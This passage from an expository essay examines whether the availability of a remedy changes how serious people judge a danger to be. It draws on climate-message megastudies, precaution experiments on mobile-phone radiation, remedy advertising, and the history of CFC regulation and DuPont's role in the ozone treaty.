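All four researchers who proposed those replications also worked on a much larger project, reported in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first ran five replication studies of three highly cited messages, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that the messages were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans in a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many treatments using the same questions.

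The journal had accepted the plan in 2023, before the results were known. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis looks best and a journal from rejecting a dull result. Six of the ten messages significantly changed more than one of the attitudes the researchers specified in advance, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

Belief in climate change and concern about it did not always respond to the same messages, according to online research notes on *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six messages raised belief. The most effective was one of the messages about scientific consensus, which tell readers how many climate scientists agree. It raised belief by 3.1 points, about 14% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Seven messages raised concern. A message about purity, which presents pollution as contamination, raised it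 most, by 2.5 points.

Campbell, Kay, Feinberg and Willer are among the megastudy's 25 authors, and the researchers who created each message had a chance to revise it, so at least one of the ten messages probably came from the work on solutions. But neither the published abstract nor the notes give a separate result for a message that changed the solution. The megastudy is mainly useful here as a guide to how much effect any short climate message can have.

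Two of the messages appear to make climate action more attractive, although neither offers a choice of solutions. In earlier research, warmth framing presented action on climate change as a way to build a more caring society, and system preservation framing presented it as a patriotic way to protect the American way of life. Warmth framing slightly lowered concern, by 0.8 points, so making action sound appealing evidently doesn't guarantee that people will find the problem more serious. System preservation framing had the largest effect of any message on people's political intentions, at 3.7 points.

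Voelkel and colleagues also found that the messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats. This fits poorly with the theory that Republicans need messages designed for them. If solution aversion were as strong as it seemed in 2014, a message with a free-market solution should have moved Republicans far more than Democrats. According to the research notes, 12 of 90 tests for a party difference were significant. Chance alone would produce four or five, so a few differences may be real, but they aren't common.

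In the megastudy, people who were already concerned about climate change tended to respond more to the messages. If defensive denial were at work, we would expect at least some of the most worried people to reject an alarming message. The megastudy is only indirect evidence against defensive denial, because people can be concerned about climate change without being frightened, and many of the messages were not alarming.

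No message increased donations to environmental causes. The consensus message that raised belief the most reduced donations by about 4 points. People can evidently become more convinced that a problem exists without becoming more willing to pay for a remedy, which is one reason not to use donations to measure how serious people think a problem is.

### How much of the original claims survives

Rode and colleagues' meta-analysis gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. It combines 76 American experiments, with 76,033 participants in total, that compared a climate message or other intervention with a control group. On average, the interventions shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval 0.05 to 0.10). At that effect size, a random person who received an intervention would have a more favourable attitude than a random person in the control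 group about 52 times in 100.

Rode and colleagues found little sign that the average concealed a few powerful messages among many useless ones. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would usually fall between −0.04 and 0.19. Neither the type of message nor the audience's politics made a statistically significant difference. Belief in climate change was easier to shift than support for policy. Messages designed to create doubt worked better than those designed to reduce it.

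The gap between 22% and 55% in the 2014 experiment is about 0.8 standard deviations by the usual conversion, or ten times the average in the meta-analysis. This is a little unfair to Campbell and Kay, because they compared two opposing solutions with each other. Rode and colleagues would usually expect either solution to shift belief by at most 0.19 standard deviations. If a carbon tax lowered Republicans' belief by that much and green technology raised it by that much, the gap would be 0.38, less than half of what Campbell and Kay found.

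The 2014 figure could still be right. Rode and colleagues had too few experiments with economic messages to separate messages that promoted the free market from those that warned of economic damage, so free-market solutions could be an exception. Also, if many people's estimates are close to the question's cut-off of 3.2 degrees, a small shift in those estimates can produce a large change in percentages. Even so, an effect of 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations is more plausible than one of 0.8, because the original experiment was small and most climate messages have little effect.

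Experiments on several topics, and with people on both sides of politics, support the general claim that a disliked solution can make people take a problem less seriously. But most of the direct evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the claim, and the more recent experiments mix judgements of seriousness with judgements of priority. Campbell and Kay suggest only that solution aversion may explain part of Republicans' scepticism, and no later research shows that it explains most of it.

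Feinberg and Willer's claim has less support. It rests on data from 142 people, only 97 of whom took part in an experiment that varied the solution. The meta-analysis of fear appeals found that frightening messages do not backfire in general, though a rise in scepticism among strong just-world believers could be too small to show up in an average. Leaving out a solution might make some people doubt climate change, but nobody has yet shown that it does so reliably.

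One experiment could test both claims. Every participant would read the same forecast, followed by a solution they like, a solution they dislike, a statement that no solution is known, or nothing more. They would then estimate how much warming to expect and how many people it would harm. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, and about 1,600 in each to detect a difference of 0.1. To study Republicans separately, they would need that many Republicans in each group, which is more than took part in any of Campbell and Kay's 2014 experiments.

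## Protective measures that make a danger look larger or smaller

Residents who believe the council would have acted if the water were dangerous should worry more when it does act. One who sees workmen fitting a filter at the well may conclude that someone at the town hall takes the solvent seriously. Researchers can therefore also study the inference from inaction by telling people about a protective measure, instead of telling them that nobody has acted, and seeing whether the danger then seems more real.

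Most experiments of this kind are about mobile phones, which exchange radio waves with masts called base stations. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that the radiation does harm below the recommended limits, although the International Agency for Research on Cancer classes radiation from phones as "possibly carcinogenic". Many governments suggest precautions anyway, such as using a headset. Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, cites a count in which health authorities in 20 of 35 countries did so.

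### The first experiments on phone radiation

Politicians who favour precautions often hope to calm the public. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions have that effect. They thought precautions might increase trust in the authorities and so make the risk seem smaller, or that people might take them as a sign that the risk is real.

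In October 2003, 246 people, recruited among students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria, read short texts about "electrosmog", a popular name for this radiation. Everyone read that there was a widespread debate about the risks, and that an international commission on radiation protection considered the existing limits adequate. One group read nothing about precautions. Each of the other three groups read about one of these:

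- The commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure from phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities demanded that no base stations be near schools, day-care centres or hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

Some people in each group also read that some scientists considered it quite uncertain whether current protection was sufficient. The four versions of the precaution text, each shown with or without this statement, formed a 4 × 2 design, which allows researchers to estimate the effects of the precautions and the uncertainty separately.

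Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7, and those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened. If the precautions made no difference, chance would produce differences between groups at least this large, relative to the variation within them, about nine times in 1,000 (F = 3.954, p = 0.009). If the three precautions had equal effects, the result corresponds to a rise in perceived threat of about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

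Participants had also rated six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, before they read the text. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people in the precaution groups were probably not more fearful to begin with.

Only the Swiss precaution was described as already in force. If people judge danger by what authorities do, a new legal limit should alarm them more than a demand from local communities, but the three precautions had similar effects. Perhaps people respond more to somebody wanting protection than to anyone providing it. But with only about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

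The sentence about scientific uncertainty had no significant effect, which surprised Wiedemann and Schütz because uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. They suggest that one sentence may have been too weak. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021), a later study of 344 students in Germany, found that describing doubts about whether protection was adequate increased fear but did not reduce trust in the exposure limits. People may therefore worry more both when they hear of an extra precaution and when they hear that existing protection might not be enough.

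In a second experiment, in March 2004, Wiedemann and Schütz asked 84 people to read a similar text. This time the precaution was a call by local authorities to involve residents in decisions about where to put base stations. People who read about it felt slightly more threatened, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a sample this small, even a true effect of half a standard deviation would have had only about a 60% chance of reaching significance.

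These participants also rated how much they trusted that public health was protected. Trust was about half a standard deviation lower among those who read about the precaution (F = 5.533, p = 0.021), which counts against the theory that precautions reassure people by increasing their trust. But this precaution was to involve residents, which doesn't reduce anyone's exposure, and readers who learn that authorities want to start consulting residents may infer that nobody has done so before. A stricter limit might affect trust differently.

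### Larger samples and smaller effects

*When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and ten colleagues, 2013) describes a later, much larger experiment with 3,902 social science and humanities students in nine countries, including Brazil, Japan and South Africa. The results differed between countries and only partly supported the claim that precautions make a risk seem greater. The effects were weak, and many were not significant. The experiment also provided no support for the opposite claim, that people worry less when they hear about precautions already in place.

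A meta-analysis by Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019), *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, found that information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of base stations by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about precautions would rate the risk higher than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 55% of the time. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect on ratings of the radiation in general was not statistically significant.

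The meta-analysis compared texts that differed only in the precautions, and it included only studies that told people the harm was unproven. Böhmert explains that advice about a proven danger counts as protection rather than precaution. The figures of 0.16 and 0.17 therefore describe dangers whose existence is in doubt, and they may not apply to dangers that everyone agrees exist.

Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) concluded that they could not replicate the effect found in the meta-analysis, but their result is compatible with both no effect and the meta-analysis's average. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, they assigned 1,717 Australians to six groups. People who read only that the limits were safe rated the danger of phones at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 4.35 among those who also read about precautions. That difference is about 0.1 standard deviations, with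 a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.26.

Another group in the Australian study read nothing and rated the danger at 4.07, which isn't significantly different from 4.21. The statement that existing limits protect people evidently didn't reassure the people who read it.

It is also unclear whether fear causes the effect. In *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2017), 298 Australian students read a text with or without precautions. The precautions raised perceived risk mainly among students who were not generally anxious. This suggests that students inferred the risk from the precautions, since we would expect fear to affect anxious people at least as much. But anxious students may already have thought the radiation was dangerous, and later studies of anxiety had less consistent results. Böhmert found that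 precautionary advice did not make people more anxious at the time, or more likely to report symptoms when they wrongly believed a wireless antenna was switched on. He concluded that the increase in perceived risk was too small to have further effects.

### Measures by authorities and advice to individuals

The 2005 experiments mostly used precautions that only authorities or communities could take, such as tightening a legal limit or moving a base station. More recent studies have mostly used advice that people can follow themselves.

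Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2025) tested such advice on 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. Everyone read a text about mobile phones and 5G saying there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but some uncertainty remained. About half also read about six ways to reduce their own exposure, such as keeping calls short. The researchers registered their predictions in advance.

Participants rated how worried they were and how dangerous phone radiation would be with and without precautions. The only significant increase was in Germany, where the rated danger without precautions rose from 3.21 to 3.56 out of 7. In Greece it rose from 4.40 to 4.64, which narrowly missed significance. The two countries' results are too similar to show that Greeks and Germans respond differently. Trust did not fall in either country.

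The same team then studied a further 2,169 people in the two countries. In *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), they compared the basic text with two others. One added simple advice, and the other added both the advice and an explanation of how precaution differs from preventing a known harm. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

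| Question | Basic text | Simple advice | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the radiation | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if people take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if people take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

Simple advice did not significantly affect worry or trust, but this time it raised ratings of the danger without precautions in both countries. Asking separately about the danger with and without precautions partly solves the problem with "How big a problem is the well?", because people no longer have to guess whether to count the remedy. The comparison is still imperfect, because "without precautions" may suggest reckless phone use to people who have just read a list of precautions and ordinary phone use to those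 who haven't.

Readers who received the explanation, which was meant to make the advice less alarming, were more worried than those who received only the basic text. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that some readers may have taken the amount of information as a sign of how serious the issue was.

In the earlier Australian study, Boehmert and colleagues got a similarly unexpected result when they explained why the precautions work. Readers became more convinced that the precautions were effective, but their rating of the danger without precautions rose from 4.55 to 5.05. The explanation included the fact that people's own phones expose them to more radiation than base stations do, and this fact, rather than the remedy's effectiveness, may have alarmed them.

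Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues argue that advice to individuals causes less worry than official measures because people feel less helpless when they can reduce their own exposure. The effort each measure takes may also matter. A government has to argue with phone companies to get a stricter limit, so people may assume that it wouldn't bother without evidence of harm. An agency can recommend a headset with little effort or expense, even if it thinks the risk is tiny.

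No experiment has compared the two kinds of precaution, and the early and recent studies also differ in other ways. Wiedemann and Schütz wrote about "electrosmog" in 2003, when mobile phones were less familiar, while the recent studies used more neutral terms and much larger samples of the general population. The nine-country study also weakens the distinction, because it used official measures and still found only weak effects. The stronger result in 2005 may have been partly due to chance.

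### What a reaction to action implies about inaction

If an official precaution makes a danger look slightly larger to someone who reasons consistently, its absence must make the danger look smaller, though usually not by the same amount.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the solvent has reached the well. She believes there is a 60% chance that the council would fit a filter if the water were contaminated, and a 20% chance if it weren't. If she sees a filter, her estimate should rise to 43%. If she sees none, it should fall to 11%. Now suppose she believes the council is very cautious, with a 90% chance of fitting a filter if the water were contaminated and a 50% chance if it weren't. Seeing a filter should then raise her estimate to 31%, and seeing none should lower it to about 5%. Inaction is stronger evidence of safety when the authority usually acts on slight suspicion.

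Participants in the phone experiments who did not read about precautions also can't reliably stand in for people who know that nobody has acted. Most of them read that existing limits were adequate, and none read that authorities had considered further precautions and rejected them. Some may have assumed that precautions existed. The experiments support the idea that people treat protective measures as evidence of danger, but they don't show how much people relax when no measures exist.

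### Advertised remedies for smoking and debt

Remedies can also make a risk seem smaller. *Does Marketing Products as Remedies Create "Get Out of Jail Free Cards"?* (Bolton, Cohen and Bloom, 2006) examines advertisements for products such as nicotine replacement and debt consolidation loans, which combine several debts into one. The researchers expected some people to treat a remedy as permission to continue a risky habit.

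Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where Bolton worked, describes the experiments. Some students aged 18 to 21 saw a message about a nicotine replacement product, and others saw one urging people to quit smoking. They then rated the risks and benefits of smoking and stated their intentions. The product message made non-smokers think smoking was riskier, because it reminded them that smoking is addictive and unhealthy. It made smokers think the health and addiction risks were lower, and didn't make them more likely to say they would quit.

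Debt consolidation loans had the same pattern of effects. Students who felt at risk of overspending saw less danger in it after learning about the loans, while the others saw more. According to Bolton and colleagues, the people most at risk also became more inclined to take risks.

A smoker who lowers her estimate may be right. If nicotine patches make it easier to quit, she is less likely to smoke for the rest of her life, so her overall risk is lower. But the patches don't change the harm that a lifetime of smoking would do. The researchers could have seen which of these judgements changed if they had asked about the danger with and without the remedy, as in the phone studies. Bolton also argues that advertisers exaggerate how easy it is to quit or to pay off a loan, which would make smokers and borrowers too optimistic.

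The experiments have two other limitations. Comparing an advertisement with an anti-smoking message doesn't show how either would compare with no message, so some of the difference could be due to the anti-smoking message. The researchers could randomly assign the messages but not who smoked, and smokers differ from non-smokers in more than their exposure to tobacco, for example in how much they already know about quitting.

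Other evidence on whether remedies reduce concern is mixed. Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that news of better skin cancer treatment made people less inclined to protect themselves, but reading about geoengineering did not make people less concerned about climate change.

### Control and dread

Paul Slovic's research on how people perceive risk suggests that a danger will look larger when nobody has a remedy, which is the opposite of what defensive denial and the inference from inaction predict. In work published from 1980 onwards, he and his colleagues asked people to rate the riskiness of many hazards, and also qualities such as how controllable each one was, how much dread it aroused and whether it could cause a catastrophe. People tended to give higher risk ratings to hazards that they dreaded or saw as uncontrollable.

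These are correlations across hazards, so they can't show that lack of control causes the higher ratings. Nuclear power seems less controllable than cycling, but it also seems more likely to cause a catastrophe, and people have less choice about being exposed to it. Any of these differences could explain why people rate it as riskier. The influence could also run the other way, with people who already fear nuclear power concluding that nobody can control it.

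A correlation across hazards may also not hold across people. Everyone might agree that nuclear power is riskier and less controllable than cycling, yet people with more faith in nuclear engineers might be just as worried about it as people with less. To test whether a remedy affects judgements of nuclear power, an experimenter would have to describe the same reactor to everyone and vary only what people read about its safety systems.

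The phone studies come closer to such a test because everyone rated the same radiation. In the 2026 study, simple advice made people more confident that they could reduce their exposure, but they were no less worried than those who read the basic text. So a greater sense of control doesn't always make a danger seem smaller. However, the advice may also have suggested that the radiation was harmful, which could have cancelled out any reassurance. The 2021 finding that doubts about protection increase fear fits Slovic's theory better.

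### Which way the effect runs

A protective measure gives people one reason to think that a danger exists and another to think that someone can deal with it. The first should matter more when people aren't sure there is a danger. This would explain why precautions against phone radiation tend to raise perceived risk slightly, while nicotine patches can lower it among smokers, who have heard for years that smoking kills.

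Who is at risk and what they would have to give up also seem to matter. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes can use a remedy to put off quitting, whereas a non-smoker has no use for it and mainly notices the reminder that smoking is addictive. But a remedy doesn't always reassure people who want to continue. Most people in Germany and Greece own a mobile phone, and presumably want to keep it, yet advice about using it safely did not lower their ratings of the danger.

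Who offers the protective measure may also matter. People might treat a government's costly decision as better evidence of danger than an advertisement, since a company has an obvious interest in selling its product. This is plausible, but none of the experiments held the remedy constant and changed only who offered it.

The smokers worried less when they heard of a remedy, while Ditto and colleagues' students played down their bogus enzyme deficiency when they hadn't heard of one. These reactions are nearly opposite, but both groups may have been looking for a reason not to worry. The smokers could hardly deny that smoking is harmful, but they could tell themselves that a patch would help them quit in time. The students who knew of no treatment had only just heard of the deficiency, so they could more easily decide that it was harmless.

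## Policymakers and available solutions: the case of the ozone layer

A resident can worry about the well without proposing anything, but an official who tells the council that the water is dangerous will have to say what the council should do. If she has no answer, she may look incompetent, and she will have used up a meeting that the councillors could have spent on the junction. Leaving the well off the agenda is often easier. She may still believe that ten people could fall ill, but colleagues who never hear about the well could easily conclude that the water is safe.

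Political scientists have written a good deal about how solutions affect what governments treat as a problem. Most of this work is about what governments pay attention to and act on, but it is easy to misread as a theory of how serious officials think a danger is.

### Problems, solutions and attention

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the strictest view. In *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not* (Wildavsky, 2018), a reissue of an older text, he wrote that "a difficulty is not necessarily a problem". Whether it is one depends on what he can do about it and whether trying is worth his while. He considered his inability to go to Mars only a longing. In his view, a problem in policy analysis can't exist apart from a proposed solution, and the solution needs an organisation with some incentive to carry it out.

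Wildavsky defines "problem" for people who advise organisations, and his definition does not specify how much harm a difficulty will do. An analyst could expect an untreatable solvent in a well to cause two illnesses and still deny that it is a problem in his sense. But if she leaves the well off a list of problems she gives the council, a councillor who takes the word in its ordinary sense may assume that she thinks the water is safe.

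John Kingdon, another American political scientist, asked why governments can pay attention to a problem for years without adopting a solution. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, he described problems, policies and politics as three separate streams, which can develop in any order but must come together during a "window of opportunity". He rejected the idea that officials first identify a problem, then collect possible solutions, then choose the best. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so specialists may need to have one ready. If a newspaper frightens the town about its water in March and the engineers finish their filter design in September, the councillors may by then be arguing about the bridge, even if none of them has changed their mind about the solvent.

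Anthony Downs, an economist, wrote about the public more than about officials. In *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972), he argued that most major domestic problems in the United States go through an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. Some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
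3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices from many who benefit from the present arrangements, such as motorists in a smoggy city.
4. Interest declines.
5. The problem receives only occasional attention, although agencies set up to deal with it may continue their work.

Downs thought that people in the fourth stage get discouraged, become bored, or feel threatened by the problem and suppress thoughts about it. Only the last reaction resembles defensive denial, and someone who avoids thinking about smog may still believe that it damages people's lungs. Gupta (2015), in a review of research on the cycle, also describes it as a process in which the public gains and loses interest.

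American polls from the 1970s support this distinction. In 1965, according to Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, 17% of Americans put pollution among the three national problems that most needed the government's attention. By 1970 the figure was 53%. Over the next few years pollution largely disappeared from the answers when pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems in their own words. But the share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and for water pollution it rose from 40% to 67%. Almost six in ten also thought the country was making progress against pollution. So people can stop naming a problem while taking it more seriously than before. (The pollsters didn't tell people what to assume about future action, so some of the "very serious" answers may still mix the harm with the difficulty of fixing it.)

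Public attention still affects what governments do. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's account on American government agencies and found that organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the peak of public concern. If a solution arrives ten years after that peak, governments could fail to act on the problem even if every official involved thinks it is grave.

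### Spray cans and refrigerators, 1974 to 1978

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would break down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland warned at a press conference that losing even a tenth of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the problem.

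Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but Congress held hearings before the end of the year, and a task force under President Ford called the releases "a legitimate cause for concern".

A remedy already existed for spray cans. Companies could sell roll-on deodorants, pump sprays or cans that used butane, and these were often cheaper. The manufacturer SC Johnson gave up CFCs in 1975, and almost every American company had followed by the time federal agencies banned non-essential uses in 1978. There was no substitute on the market for the CFCs in refrigerators. Pielke describes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* how Congress dealt first with the uses that had ready alternatives and left the others until later.

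Comparing hairspray with refrigerators is useful because a molecule of CFC does the same damage whichever it comes from, so officials who banned CFCs in hairspray had no scientific reason to think them harmless in refrigerators. They seem to have given refrigerators lower priority because change would have been expensive, as Wildavsky or Kingdon would lead us to expect. This doesn't show that they judged the danger smaller, or how worried they would have been if spray cans had needed CFCs too.

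Andersen and colleagues report that refrigeration and air-conditioning businesses denied the science from 1976 to 1988 and claimed that alternatives were unsafe or unavailable. They may have disbelieved the science because they had no remedy, but they also had a commercial reason to deny it. Aerosol makers had fiercely attacked the chemists in 1975, even though they had alternatives. European aerosol companies kept questioning the science and denying that alternatives existed, even though the products they sold in the United States after the ban contained no CFCs. Evidently, having a remedy already on sale doesn't guarantee that people will accept the danger, at least when they would rather not switch.

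Public statements are a poor guide to belief. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, advertised in June 1975 that it would stop making any that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman as calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study.

### The stalled years

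According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the best account of what happened inside DuPont, the company's scientists had identified several replacements for the existing CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Pielke adds that DuPont had identified one of them, HFC-134a, in 1976, and patented a process for making it in 1980. HFC-134a later became the leading alternative in car air conditioners. So DuPont did know of some remedies during these years, but they were unattractive, and its customers had no reason to pay more for them while CFCs were still legal.

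After a report by the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would deplete ozone by 16%, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to extend the aerosol rules to other uses and eventually ban the chemicals. DuPont helped set up a trade association to resist the proposal. The academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 then lowered the expected loss to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

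New atmospheric models made the danger look smaller. This made regulation less likely, which gave DuPont less reason to develop the substitutes it had found. If a missing remedy had made people doubt the danger, we would expect the search for substitutes to have failed before belief fell, but the order here was closer to the reverse. The lack of a cheap substitute could still have had some influence, since an official who knew that substitutes would be expensive may have welcomed the lower estimates and checked them less carefully. But scientists had reduced the estimate by more than half, so even an unbiased official should have worried less.

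Public interest had already faded. Maxwell and Briscoe say that it waned, along with media coverage, after the spray cans disappeared. Many people may have thought the problem was solved, in which case a partial remedy reduced attention to the part that remained. Downs's explanation, that people lose interest when they realise what a solution would cost, does not quite fit, because most people had never had to face the cost of replacing CFCs in refrigerators.

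### The ozone hole

In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, a treaty that committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. In May, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Researchers had expected a slow decline over many decades, and nobody had predicted a hole.

Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or some natural process had caused the ozone hole. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one.

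At this step concern clearly rose before a better remedy arrived. The substitutes for use in refrigerators were still the expensive ones that DuPont had put aside a few years earlier. If the lack of an acceptable substitute had been enough to keep officials from taking the danger seriously, the hole should have had much less effect on them. Still, knowing that substitutes existed, even expensive ones, may have given officials some confidence that they would have lacked if they had read that none were possible.

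### DuPont changes its position

By June 1986, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the CFC sales lost to the aerosol ban. That month, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to work out what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found that ozone would decline significantly under almost every scenario they tested, and concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. DuPont publicly supported international limits that September.

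DuPont's managers had other reasons to agree. They expected strict American rules if there was no treaty. CFCs earned them little because the aerosol ban had left the industry with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. European producers suspected DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. They still supplied a large aerosol market and accepted limits only reluctantly.

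Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy shows that the company's claims about substitutes changed along with its position on regulation.

| Period | Research on substitutes | DuPont's claims about substitutes | DuPont's position on CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 1970s | $3–4 million a year | None effective for refrigeration or electronics | Science too weak to justify wide regulation |
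| Early 1980s | None | None effective for refrigeration or electronics | Led opposition to further controls |
| 1986–87 | Less than half the company's average, relative to sales | Available, or possible in the foreseeable future | Supported an international limit |
| 1988–95 | Company average in 1988, then heavy investment | Not yet viable for every use | Phase-out, but with continued production |

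This makes the order of events hard to interpret. DuPont had much of the control over whether substitutes existed, and even more over what outsiders heard about them, so the prospect of substitutes in 1986 may not be what led it to accept the danger. Its claims became more optimistic roughly two years before its spending reached the company's average. Officials who judged the remedy by what producers told them were therefore partly hearing the producers' view of regulation.

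### The Montreal Protocol and the following spring

Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, the case for strict limits became much stronger. In 1987 experts working for the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost only three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, or about $4 to $9 a kilogram. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers would hardly notice the increase.

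In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. President Reagan endorsed it and the Senate ratified it unanimously, according to Senate testimony by the American diplomat Richard Benedick (2005). The public was not greatly alarmed. In an American poll that winter, ozone depletion ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it.

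Governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came shortly afterwards, when results from research flights over Antarctica appeared. The signing is the step that best fits the idea that a promised remedy helps officials accept a danger, because the promise came before the evidence was conclusive. But the hole had appeared before the remedy was promised, and officials can sign a treaty as a precaution against a danger they think is only fairly likely.

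Policymakers also didn't need to agree on a remedy for every use. The protocol limited CFCs and left companies to decide how to meet the limit. Electronics firms soon switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's new solvent. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to the kind of substitute DuPont was developing. Most of the rest had moved to unrelated technologies.

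The events of early 1988 most clearly separate the effect of evidence from the effect of an available remedy. When American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, the company replied that severe cutbacks would be "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible". In March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere was already declining, by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

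New evidence, not a new remedy, explains the timing, since the available chemicals can't have improved much in those few weeks. McFarland, who had served on the panel, recommended the change as soon as the report was public. But DuPont's managers also knew that the report would lead to faster regulation, and one vice-president argued that the company should announce a phase-out before its competitors did. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already made its choice in 1986, and that the report only made it act sooner.

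After that, DuPont, which had spent years pointing out how uncertain the science was, began to stress the risks of delay. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. This could be an example of solution attraction, the opposite of solution aversion, but a company with new products to sell may also emphasise a danger it has believed in all along.

### Why historians weigh the causes differently

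In one influential account, science deserves most of the credit. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, attributes this view to Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the political scientist Peter Haas, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme. On this view, scientists' united assessment of the danger left sceptics with little influence.

Grundmann objects that perhaps the most important report on long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, after the treaty. He puts more weight on the spray-can alternatives, the low cost of later substitutes, and the rivalry between American companies, which had lost sales to the aerosol ban, and European ones, which had not. His point about timing counts strongly against the view that settled science produced the treaty, but less against the view that an alarming and unexplained hole did. Maxwell and Briscoe are closer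 to the second view, arguing that the hole, the threat of American regulation and DuPont's hope of profit were all important.

Pielke argues that technology and regulation drove each other. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who wrote that in many people's minds "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation", and that without regulation there could be no substitutes. *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, published in The Scientist at the time, supports the claim that substitutes depended on regulation. It describes how the treaty and DuPont's response to it turned a quiet area of research into a race. The claim that regulation depended on the promise of substitutes is harder to check, because it is about what people thought.

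These writers mostly disagree about why governments and companies acted. Even if Grundmann is right about costs, officials may have been convinced of the danger years before they restricted CFCs in refrigerators. In that case, cheaper substitutes would have made the problem a higher priority without changing how serious officials thought it was.

### What the record leaves open about officials

The ozone record is good evidence about dates, votes and spending, but much worse evidence about private beliefs. It shows that concern can rise sharply while the known remedies are expensive, and that officials tend to act first where a remedy is cheap. There was no comparison group of officials who learned of the ozone hole but heard that CFCs were irreplaceable. The evidence, the prospects for substitutes and the threat of regulation also changed together from 1985 to 1987.

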